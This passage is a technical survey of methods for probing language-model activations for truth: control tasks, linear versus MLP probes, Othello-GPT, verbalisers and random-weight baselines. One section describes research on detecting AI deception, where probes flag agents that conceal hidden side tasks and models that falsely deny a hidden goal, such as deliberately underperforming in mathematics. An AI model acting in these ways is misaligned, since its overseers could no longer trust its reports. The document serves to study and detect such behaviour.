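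Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied a permutation test to a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. Each example was a request that conflicted mildly with values developers usually train into models, and the label was whether Llama-3.3-70B had responded with a clarifying question, as it did in 42 cases. Because such a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is a signal, Jalal-Kamali measured accuracy by cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. He chose the penalty on large weights using only the training parts.

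Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, peaked at 0.866. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, giving a p-value of about 0.005 at each layer. He compared each layer only with its own shuffles, so the test doesn't account for choosing the best layer. But accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so this choice probably had little effect on the peak.

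The test showed that the probe had not succeeded by chance, but it did not show what the probe had detected. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. That probe still reached 0.72, which he attributes to the ambiguity of the prompts themselves.

Labels for paired statements need to be shuffled within each pair. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how models represent diagnostic evidence, groups its examples by scenario. In each permutation, it draws a random exchange of labels for each group and applies it to the whole group. For pairs with one true and one false statement about the same city, this means tossing a coin for each city and swapping its two labels on heads. Each city then keeps one "true" and one "false" label, whereas shuffling labels across individual statements would give many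 cities two "true" labels.

This difference changes the chance level when one statement of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A probe that remembers the label of one Paris statement and applies it to the other will always be wrong, with real or swapped labels, because the two have opposite labels. Swapping labels within pairs accounts for this, while shuffling the labels of single statements suggests a chance level of 50%.

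### One random label per city

The city dataset of Marks and Tegmark has one true and one false statement about each city, plus the negation of each. The entity-level control labels each city "true" or "false" by coin toss. If Paris gets "true", then "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Canada" both get that label. The probe trains on one of these two statements, chosen at random, and is tested on the other.

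With 750 training statements and 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can fit all the training labels. Its test score depends on whether it can identify a city, such as Paris, in a statement that names a different country. If the city's identity is still linearly decodable from the activation over the full stop, the score can approach 100%. If the model has discarded the city's identity by that layer, the score will be near 50%. The control score depends on the model as well as the probe, as Li and colleagues found for tagging.

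In an invented example, a linear probe and an MLP both score 97% on truth, but 70% and 90% on the random city labels, so their selectivities are 27 and 7 points. In tagging, this result would favour the linear probe, because the MLP could have done well on the real task by memorising each word's usual tag. In the city dataset, memorising a label for each city doesn't help with truth, because the two statements about a city have opposite truth values. A probe that only looked up the city would score 100% on the control and 0% on the real task, so city lookup cannot explain the MLP's 97%.

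Entity-level selectivity is more informative when entities predict truth. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about each of many people, and nine of the ten are true for half of the people and false for the other half. A probe that learned which half each person belongs to could reach 90% accuracy on new statements about them without detecting truth. A low score on random labels for people would make it less likely that the probe is doing this, because it would show that the probe has trouble telling people apart. A high score would leave the possibility open, and the researcher would have to balance the dataset or test on new people.

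Countries also recur across statements, so one can toss a coin for each country instead. Marks and Tegmark sampled the countries for their false statements in a way that reduced the risk of a probe looking up labels by country. They also noticed that activations over the last word of a statement sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true. A probe trained on random country labels would probably score higher on those activations than on activations over the full stop.

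No published study seems to apply an entity-level control to a truth probe, so the figures it would produce on real activations are unknown.

### When the test cities are new

The formula for the accuracy of a lookup table in tagging, 1 − u · e, also applies to cities. Here u is the share of test statements about cities that are missing from the training data, and a guess about such a city is wrong half the time. A perfect city lookup therefore has a control accuracy of

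1 − u/2

For the 1,500 illustrative statements, this gives the following expected accuracies for a probe that looks up the city and guesses when it is new:

| Division of the statements | Random city labels | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| One statement per city in training, the other in the test | 100% | 0% |
| Random 80% in training, 20% in the test | 90% | 10% |
| All statements about a city on the same side | 50% | 50% |

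A random 80/20 split, which Marks and Tegmark used within a dataset, puts the other statement about a test city in the training set about four times out of five. If the researcher instead keeps all statements about a city on the same side of the split, u is 1 and control accuracy falls to chance, because the label of a new city is an independent coin toss. Each prediction is therefore right with probability one half, regardless of the probe's capacity or the model, even if the activations for Paris and Lyon are very similar.

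In expectation, selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points. A probe with 96% accuracy has a selectivity of 46 and one with 90% has 40, so selectivity ranks them exactly as accuracy does. Subtracting the accuracy from a single control run can make the comparison worse, because it adds noise. With 150 test cities and a probe that gives both statements about a city the same answer, control accuracy varies by about 4 points from one set of coin tosses to another.

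The entity-level control also measures nothing when a probe is tested on a different topic from the one it was trained on. If a researcher trains a probe on statements about cities and tests it on Spanish–English translations, no city recurs, so random city labels cannot carry over. Such transfer is still better evidence that a probe detects truth than accuracy on the training topic.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not apply to their experiment. They trained probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and put each word in only one of the training, validation and test sets. A probe that had memorised the counts for whole words would therefore score at chance on new ones. They add that their probes were linear and that a count depends on spelling, which a token's identity does not directly provide.

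Datta and colleagues' argument is right about whole words, but their conclusion that the results reflect "genuine representation content rather than superficial memorization" is broader than this supports. For words of several tokens, they probed the activation over the last one. An ending such as "ness" can recur in many words, and a probe that had memorised that the ending contains two occurrences of "s" could do better than chance on a new word. They anticipate this objection by noting that each new word is a new combination of tokens, which rules out memorisation of the full combination but not of its parts. They also ran a stricter test in which no token appeared in more than one set.

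A truth probe tested on held-out cities may still rely on countries and sentence forms that also appear in its training data. A researcher can hold these out too, or assign random labels to them as a control. Neither method rules out the possibility that the probe itself computes the truth value from facts the model represents.

### Random labels for sentence forms

A template-level control measures how well a probe can recognise the form of a sentence. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a suitable dataset. It has 37 relations (such as a musician's record label or the armed force someone served in), each with one handwritten template. Every subject has one true and one false statement, and the false one takes its object from another subject of the same relation.

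The control would label each of the 37 templates "true" or "false" by coin toss. All statements of the form "X served in Y" might become "true" and all those about record labels "false". If the relation is linearly decodable from the activations, a linear probe could learn these labels almost perfectly. As with cities, this would not discredit a probe's accuracy on truth, because each template in the real dataset has as many true statements as false ones. The control is relevant when some templates produce true statements more often than others.

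The control also needs many templates. Plain and negated city statements have only two templates between them, so there are just four ways to assign random labels by template. Two of these give every statement the same label. The other two separate statements with "not" from those without it, which makes the control a test of whether the probe can detect negation. A probe could score high on that test without memorising arbitrary labels, because the model may well represent negation anyway.

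Holding out whole forms avoids this problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) did this with probes for properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. The stories came from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario. Yu, Kong and colleagues trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, to limit how much shared backgrounds and templates could inflate the score. A template-level control would score at chance on such a split, for the same reason that a city-level control does on new cities.

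### Positions in a chain of reasoning

The closest published counterpart to an entity-level control on a truth probe concerns token position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded a model's activation at each token of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. They then asked the model the same question, told it to answer directly, and replaced its last activation before the answer with a recorded one. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the recorded activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed".

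They trained linear probes to predict this label at three late layers, for each of 25 tasks and two models. The label marks whether an activation leads to a correct answer, not whether a statement is true. Their main results use one of these layers in each model, for a total of 50 probes. They tested every probe on questions that were not in its training data.

Activations from early in a chain led to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the position of a token and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to measure this. The origin control gives every position in the chain one random label, shared across all questions of a task. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position, so that each position retains its success rate. These were the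 mean AUROCs over the 25 tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Both controls stay above 0.5 on new test questions because the same positions recur in them. A probe that has learned the random label of the tenth token can use it in any chain. Mean selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197 against the origin control, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the within-position control. All 50 probes had positive within-position selectivity. The weakest probe, for a causal judgement task on Qwen, had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control.

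The two selectivities are on different scales. The origin control tests whether a probe can look up a position, and a probe that could identify every position would score 1.0 because each position has a fixed label. On the within-position control, that probe's score would be limited by how much success rates differ between positions. This control estimates how much of the real score position lookup could explain, and the low values of 0.552 and 0.532 suggest that it explains little.

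However, the within-position shuffle also removes differences between questions. If some questions have many recovering activations and others few, a probe could detect the easy questions and give all their activations high scores. That probe would score higher than the within-position control without distinguishing between activations in the same chain. The control probes also used the penalty that worked best for the real labels, so they might have scored higher with a penalty chosen for their own labels.

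Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. They dropped the origin control for these tests because one task's random position labels are unrelated to another's, which would have made the control uninformative. They kept the within-position control because success rates can follow a similar pattern in different tasks. Its mean AUROC was 0.518 on Llama and 0.507 on Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

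Researchers could adapt the within-position shuffle to truth by shuffling labels among statements about the same country or with the same template. Each country or template would keep its share of true statements, and the control score would estimate how much a probe gains from these shares alone. If each had equal numbers of true and false statements, the control would score at chance. In claims collected from the web or from a language model, where the share of true statements may vary by topic, the control could show how much of a truth probe's accuracy comes from detecting a statement's topic.

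## Whether a nonlinear probe works out truth by itself

A control task with random labels measures how well a probe can memorise. A probe that memorises nothing may still compute the truth value from other information in the activation, and an MLP probe can combine that information in ways that a linear probe cannot. If an MLP probe scores higher than a linear one, the language model may represent truth in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect, or the probe may have computed the truth value itself.

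### Memorising, calculating and comparing

A probe can label statements correctly by three routes that do not require the language model to have judged them.

It can memorise facts from its training labels, in which case the people who labelled the data supplied the knowledge.

A nonlinear probe can calculate whether a statement is true from parts of the statement that the activation encodes. For example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) includes the equation "13+71=84". The activation may record only the three numbers. A probe that has learned to add from other equations can then check this one, using nothing from the model except a record of the text.

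A nonlinear probe can also compare the country that the model retrieves for a city with the country named in the sentence. The probe then gets the geographical information from the model but computes for itself whether the sentence is true.

A probe that works out truth by making its own comparisons would still be useful for checking facts, but its accuracy would not show that the model itself separates true statements from false ones.

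### A match between two features

A small example shows why comparison requires a nonlinear probe. Let a stand for the country the model recalls for a city, +1 for France and −1 for Canada, and let s stand for the country the sentence claims, coded the same way. Each feature has its own axis in the activation. The statement is true when a = s. The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

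| Recalled country | Claimed country | a | s | Statement | a + s | ReLU(a + s) + ReLU(−a − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | France | +1 | +1 | true | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | Canada | −1 | −1 | true | −2 | 2 |
| France | Canada | +1 | −1 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | France | −1 | +1 | false | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe scores each case by αa + βs + b, for some weights α and β. Suppose it scores the true France–France case above the false France–Canada case. Reversing the signs of both features turns these into Canada–Canada and Canada–France and reverses the order of their scores, so the probe scores the false Canada–France case above the true Canada–Canada case. Every correctly ordered pair of a true and a false case has a wrongly ordered counterpart like this, so if the four cases are equally frequent, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights.

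Accuracy can hide this failure. A probe that computes a + s and calls a statement true when the sum is above 1 gets three of the four cases right, for an accuracy of 75%, but it ranks true statements above false ones no better than chance.

An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem. One unit computes ReLU(a + s), the other computes ReLU(−a − s), and their sum is 2 when the countries match and 0 when they don't. Restricting the size of an MLP therefore does little to prevent such comparisons, since even the MLP with 10 hidden units that Hewitt and Liang found fairly selective could make five of them.

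The language model can also make the comparison itself. If one of its layers adds a feature m that is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a linear probe can put all its weight on m and reach an AUROC of 1.0. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence of a truth value in the model than an MLP's. It isn't proof, because layers with random weights also produce combined features from which a linear probe may extract a match. In addition, real datasets rarely contain the four cases equally often, and a linear probe can exploit any imbalance.

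### New cities and new sums

Whether a probe could have calculated the answers depends on the subject of the statements. In an addition problem, let x and y be the two numbers and z the proposed sum, each on its own axis. A linear probe can compute the error

d = x + y − z

but this does not separate true equations from false ones, because d is zero for a correct sum and may be positive or negative for a wrong one. Two hidden units are again enough, since ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) equals the size of the error, whatever its sign. An MLP could learn these weights from its training equations and apply them to sums it has never encountered. High accuracy on new equations is therefore weak evidence that the language model did the addition.

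High accuracy on facts about entities absent from the probe's training data is much stronger evidence that the probe isn't working out truth by itself. No rule connects the name "Quito" to Ecuador, so a probe trained on other cities needs the model's knowledge to judge whether Quito is in Ecuador. Some names do hint at their country, as "Villeneuve" suggests France, and researchers can measure how much such clues help by training a classifier on the text alone.

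However, a probe that succeeds on new cities may itself still be comparing the recalled country with the claimed one. Holding out countries as well makes the test stricter. A probe trained on France and Canada has had no examples showing which features represent Ecuador as a recalled country and which represent it as a claimed one. If the probe still succeeds on Ecuador, either the model has computed the match or it encodes all countries so similarly that one learned comparison works for all of them.

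Poulis and colleagues compared facts with arithmetic, using linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. On equations with one operation, where wrong answers were off by at most 10, the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and rose in later layers. One would expect this delay if the model needs many layers to work out the result and compare it with the proposed answer.

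They also tested a probe trained on one-operation equations on three kinds of city statement: plain, negated and joined in pairs. At layer 25, its mean AUROC was 0.96. A probe that had learned only arithmetic would fail on statements about cities, so this result is better evidence of a shared truth feature than any score on new equations.

Linear probes did much worse on longer equations. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three, and retraining on three operations did not produce a strong probe either. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the model might encode the truth of these equations nonlinearly. A higher score from an MLP probe would not establish this, because the MLP might have done the remaining arithmetic itself.

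### The 2023 probes and negation

One of the first truth probes was an MLP. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained it on activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the probe as having three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a probe of this size has about 1.1 million weights, while a linear probe has 4,096.

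Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Because the test topic was new, the probe could not rely on memorised labels for entities such as companies or chemical elements.

For comparison, they trained the same classifier on sentence embeddings from BERT, an earlier and much smaller model, and it did barely better than chance. This is evidence against the classifier working out truth by itself, since it evidently could not judge new topics from just any encoding of the sentence. But BERT also holds far fewer facts than the larger models. The comparison therefore shows that the facts came from the language model, but it does not show whether the model or the classifier matched them with the statement.

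In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) concluded that the probe did not generalise "in very basic ways", since it failed on negated statements. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilt the same probe and found that its accuracy also falls when the statements are reworded.

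Negation has the same structure as the example with a and s. Let g be +1 if the statement names the city's actual country and −1 if it names another, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". A statement is true when g = n. "Paris is in France" has g = n = +1, "Paris is not in Canada" has g = n = −1, and both are true. Azaria and Mitchell trained only on plain statements, where n is always +1, so a probe could get every training example right by detecting g, but it would then get every negated statement wrong.

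Poulis and colleagues observed almost exactly this with linear probes. Probes trained on plain city statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Linear probes can therefore fail on negation too. The failure comes from training data in which a statement is true exactly when it names the city's actual country.

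*Truth is Universal* (2024) describes Marks and Tegmark's finding that a linear probe trained on both plain and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and new types of statement. A linear probe could not have done this from g and n alone, so the model's activations at the layers they used must have contained something closer to truth itself.

Measurements by Poulis and colleagues indicate where this happens in Llama-3.1-8B. They used two directions in activation space, a general one that separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated, and one whose sign flips under negation, as g does. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. An MLP trained on both kinds of statement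 might score well at layer 7 by combining g and n, and equally well at layer 20 by detecting a truth value that was already there, so its score alone would not distinguish the two.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-documented case of a nonlinear probe completing a computation involves a language model trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of squares, only to predict legal next moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, 0.01% of its predictions were illegal.

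Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of squares at every layer, while an MLP with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On a copy of the network with random weights, the MLP did only slightly better than the linear probe, with an error of about 26%. Because the MLP could not reconstruct the board from a random network's activations, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, and did so nonlinearly.

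Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These were the highest accuracies of each kind of probe, in per cent:

| Probe | Labels | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | empty, black, white | 75.0 |
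| MLP | empty, black, white | 98.7 |
| Linear | empty, mine, yours | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for a linear probe with the new labels, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Its colour therefore depends on whether two features match, just as truth depends on whether a = s. The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The MLP scored much higher because it could compare ownership with whose turn it was and work out the colour itself.

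The random network had not revealed this because its activations did not provide the ownership of each disc in a form the MLP could use, so the MLP had nothing to compare. The control correctly showed that the probe did not do all the computation, but the probe could still have done some of it.

Experiments that edited the activations showed that the model uses this information. When researchers edit an activation to flip a disc, the predicted moves should become the legal moves for the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per board. Edits guided by the MLP reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction reduced it to 0.10. The MLP probe had correctly indicated that the model tracks the board, but the conclusion that the representation was nonlinear depended on the choice of labels.

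The same could happen with truth. A model might represent whether a statement agrees with the preceding text, or whether a typical author would assert it, and an MLP might convert such a feature into the researcher's labels. The MLP's higher score would then be a reason to look for better labels. Researchers can use the rules of Othello to guess what those labels might be, but they have no comparable guide for truth.

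### Linear and MLP probes on truth in 2026

In recent comparisons on true and false text, MLP probes have had little or no advantage over linear ones. *How Context Shapes Truth*, published in January 2026, compared four types of probe, including an MLP, on four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, were the most accurate.

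The prompts in that study instructed the model either to support or to refute a claim, and the label recorded whether what it was about to write was true. The label therefore depends on whether the instruction matches the claim's truth, since supporting a true claim and refuting a false one both produce true text. In a balanced dataset, a linear probe would fail if the activation held the instruction and the claim's truth only on separate axes. The success of linear probes suggests that the models had already combined the two. However, the datasets had only 500 to about 1,700 claims, which favours simpler probes.

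In June 2026, Aiersilan, in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared linear probes with MLPs that had two hidden layers. The test covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight, and four datasets of true and false answers or claims. Averaged over the three models, the scores at each probe's best layer were:

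| Dataset | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.911 | 0.916 | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| HaluEval (answers with a source text) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia) | 0.945 | 0.946 | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Synthetic facts | 0.999 | 1.000 | 93.6% | 98.5% |

The AUROCs of the linear probe and the MLP differed by at most 0.010 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, from which Aiersilan infers that the truth signal is approximately linear. The MLP was still 3 to 6 points more accurate on the synthetic facts, which concern capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. Since both probes ranked these statements almost perfectly, the linear probe's errors must come mainly from where its 0.5 threshold falls, not from an inability to separate true from false.

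The datasets were too small to show much about nonlinear structure. Each had 400 examples, with 280 used for training and 80 for testing. With 280 examples and about 4,000 dimensions, either kind of probe can probably fit the training data perfectly, so little in training would push an MLP toward a nonlinear solution. On HaluEval, a single measure of how widely the model's first layer spreads its attention separated true from false answers with an AUROC of up to 0.941. A probe, whether linear or nonlinear, may be picking up something equally simple there.

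The October 2026 comparison used far more data and much larger models. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts and trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. This differs from detecting whether a statement is true, because a model's beliefs can be wrong. In most training examples, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same transcript.

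About three quarters of the examples end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "Yes" or "No" reply. The reply is false if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after an honest one, so the label again depends on whether the reply matches the honesty of the earlier answer. When testing a probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues often supplied both replies in turn and took the difference between their scores. If the activation represented the honesty of the earlier answer and the word of the reply only on separate axes, a linear probe would give the same difference for honest and deceptive transcripts. If a linear probe succeeds on this measure, the model must therefore have combined the two in some way.

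They tested four types of probe on simulated office and coding tasks in which an agent sometimes pursued a hidden side task. The linear probe and the MLP (256 hidden units) each used a single token and averaged the scores of probes at several layers. The other two, which processed many tokens and layers together, were a small transformer and a probe that multiplied pairs of features. Multiplication solves the example with a and s directly, because a · s is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

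On the larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On that model, the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP 0.94 and the other two 0.98. The linear probe and the MLP used the same activations, so the 0.05 difference between them comes from the MLP's ability to combine features. The further gain to 0.98 may also come from the additional tokens and layers. The scores cannot show whether Kimi K3 represents falsehoods in a less linear form or the probe has to do more of the comparison itself.

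One of their experiments does show that the probe used information from the model's activations. They compared two fine-tuned versions of a model that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the transformer probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe could not have worked this out from the text alone, because the answer depended on how each version had been trained. But since the probe is itself a small transformer, it may still have compared the denial with a goal encoded elsewhere in the activations.

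### What nonlinear probes are good for

A preference for linear probes rests on the assumption that models represent concepts along straight directions, which they don't always do. Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can pick out any single day or run of neighbouring days, but only a nonlinear probe such as an MLP can pick out a set like Monday and Thursday. If truth had a similarly curved representation, a researcher who used only linear probes would underestimate how much information about truth the model represents.

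Othello-GPT also gives a practical reason to use nonlinear probes. The MLP probe recovered the board before anyone had tried the labels "mine" and "yours", and researchers using only linear probes might have concluded that the model did not represent the board. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models represent different kinds of deception along different directions, which a single linear probe would have trouble covering.

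Nonlinear probes have also been useful for changing what a model writes. Inference-time intervention, introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, uses linear probes to choose places in the model where a shift along a "truthful" direction makes its answers more accurate. In 2024, Hoscilowicz and colleagues replaced the linear probes with MLP probes and reported higher scores on TruthfulQA. An intervention tests whether the chosen places affect the output, which cannot be learned from probe accuracy alone. But the MLP only selects the places, so the higher scores do not show that the model represents truth nonlinearly.

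For monitoring, it may not matter whether the model or the probe makes the comparison. An alarm that reliably goes off when an agent conceals a side task is useful to its operator even if the probe combined two features that the model kept separate. The distinction matters when someone cites the probe as evidence of what the model represents. Reporting the linear and MLP scores side by side would then help, and description length can account for the larger probe's complexity in bits.

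### Language models as probes

The largest probes are language models, called verbalisers, that describe another model's activations in words. Researchers insert activations from the target model into the verbaliser and ask it a question such as "What is the name of the city?" One method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation of a single token and usually needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all tokens at one layer into a verbaliser fine-tuned to answer questions about them.

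A verbaliser has its own store of world knowledge, which removes the best safeguard against a probe that supplies the answer itself. An MLP trained on other cities can get information about Quito only from the activation. A verbaliser already contains the information that Quito is in Ecuador, so if it can recover the sentence from the activations, it can judge the statement even if the target model has no information about where Quito is.

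*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often this happens. The first test used a standard set of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbaliser, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when it received only the text of the prompt, without any activations. With a Mistral model, the text alone gave higher accuracy than either method.

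They then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the target's activations, and passed only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy answered 82% of questions about currencies correctly, compared with 79% for LIT. The activations therefore preserve enough of the sentence for a verbaliser to answer from its own knowledge, so a verbaliser's accuracy on such questions is weak evidence about the target.

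To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people. In one version, a person's name gave clues to attributes such as country of origin, and LIT named the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer gave clues, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned the biographies.

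The most direct demonstration is the reverse experiment, in which the researchers taught the invented biographies to the verbaliser and not to the target. A faithful description of the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but LIT answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses could explain the lowest scores. Patchscopes also had an easier test because it produced one output per layer, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of them. Even so, the invented attributes could only have come from the verbaliser.

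When both models had learned the biographies, a logistic regression probe did about as well as LIT, scoring 18% to 38% on people who were not in its training data. The probe's only information about these people came from the activations, so its modest score is easier to interpret than a similar score from a verbaliser.

Later verbalisers, called activation oracles, are trained on a wider range of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that theirs could recover biographical facts that fine-tuning had added to a target model and that did not appear in the prompt. This addresses the zero scores of the earlier methods, because an oracle without those facts can only have obtained them from the activations. It doesn't guarantee that an oracle will rely on the activations for a question it could answer by itself.

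Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles to investigate a case where their probe seemed to fail. The model had a hidden goal of underperforming in mathematics, and the probe distinguished its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The oracles, together with other tests, suggested that the model did not represent itself as having the goal in that context. When an example of the hidden behaviour appeared earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93, which supports this explanation. The oracles' answers are harder to interpret, because an oracle that failed to detect an unfamiliar goal would have given the same ones.

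## Untrained networks, random directions and text-only classifiers

Researchers can also keep the true labels and replace another part of the test. They can swap the trained model for an untrained one, the probe's direction for a random one, or the activations for the text alone. If the score hardly drops, it did not depend much on the part they replaced.

### Llama with random weights

The crudest baseline is a probe trained on random vectors that have no connection to the sentences, as *Probing with Noise* (2022) describes. Such a probe can learn only how common each label is, so it scores at chance when true and false statements are equally frequent. An untrained network is a stricter baseline because its activations still depend on the text.

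Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and ran statements about animals and the classes they belong to through it. They trained four types of probe on the activations from layer 12, using 70% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. They then did the same with the trained weights and obtained these AUROCs:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained weights |
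|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| MLP | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The probes therefore cannot score perfectly on just any encoding of these sentences. The result also makes it unlikely that simple word patterns are enough to predict the answers, since a probe can usually detect individual words even in a random network's activations.

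Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of pretraining. The probe's success certainly required something the model learned in training, but not necessarily a representation of truth. A network with random weights encodes no facts about animals, so a probe on it should score at chance whether or not the trained model represents truth. The trained model may only retrieve the animal's class and leave the comparison to the probe, or it may represent another learned property that correlates with truth.

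The test also covers only one model, one topic and one layer. Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 because the true and false statements were furthest apart there in the trained model, relative to the spread within each group. A random network may have a different best layer, since words may be easier to detect closer to the input. Bao and colleagues also report only one score per probe, so it is unclear whether the mass-mean probe's 0.58 is more than noise.

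Bao and colleagues also compared trained models by training probes on plain statements and testing them on the negated versions, for six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with its instruction-tuned version. The types of probe and the statements were the same throughout, so the differences come from the models. Since all of these models have learned facts, comparing them tells us more about how they represent truth than comparing them with a random network would. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which even a random direction can achieve.

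### A linear probe on random layers

A linear probe on an untrained network is still a nonlinear classifier of the text. Let x be the input to a single random layer, with random weights U and constants c. A linear probe on the layer's output computes

p = σ(w · φ(Ux + c) + b)

This is the formula for an MLP probe with one hidden layer, except that U and c keep their random values and training adjusts only w and b.

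A random layer can even help a linear probe detect whether two features match, such as the recalled country a and the claimed country s, each coded as +1 or −1. Suppose a random unit computes ReLU(0.6a + 0.2s). Its value is 0.8 when both features are +1 and 0 when both are −1, so it averages 0.4 when they match. When they differ, its values are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. For any weights, the gap between these averages equals the smaller absolute weight, so it disappears only if one of the weights is zero.

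This unit alone is a poor classifier, because its output depends more on a than on whether a and s match. If another unit computes ReLU(−0.6a − 0.2s), the two outputs add up to 0.8 for a match and 0.4 for a mismatch, so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold of 0.6. A random layer rarely contains two units with exactly opposite weights, but with enough units a probe can find weights that cancel the separate effects of a and s.

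Random layers work well for some purposes. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* cites an early finding that linear combinations of features from an untrained one-layer image network performed about as well as fully trained networks. In linguistics, probes on untrained networks can also be accurate when the words themselves largely determine the label. A high score on an untrained network therefore means that a simple nonlinear function of the text may be enough for the task. Researchers have compared untrained networks with trained ones by description length as well as accuracy.

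### The exclusive-or debate

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe cannot extract it if the activation represents the two features only on separate axes. In a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks reported that XORs nevertheless seem to be linearly decodable from language models' activations. The post started a debate about how to interpret linear probes.

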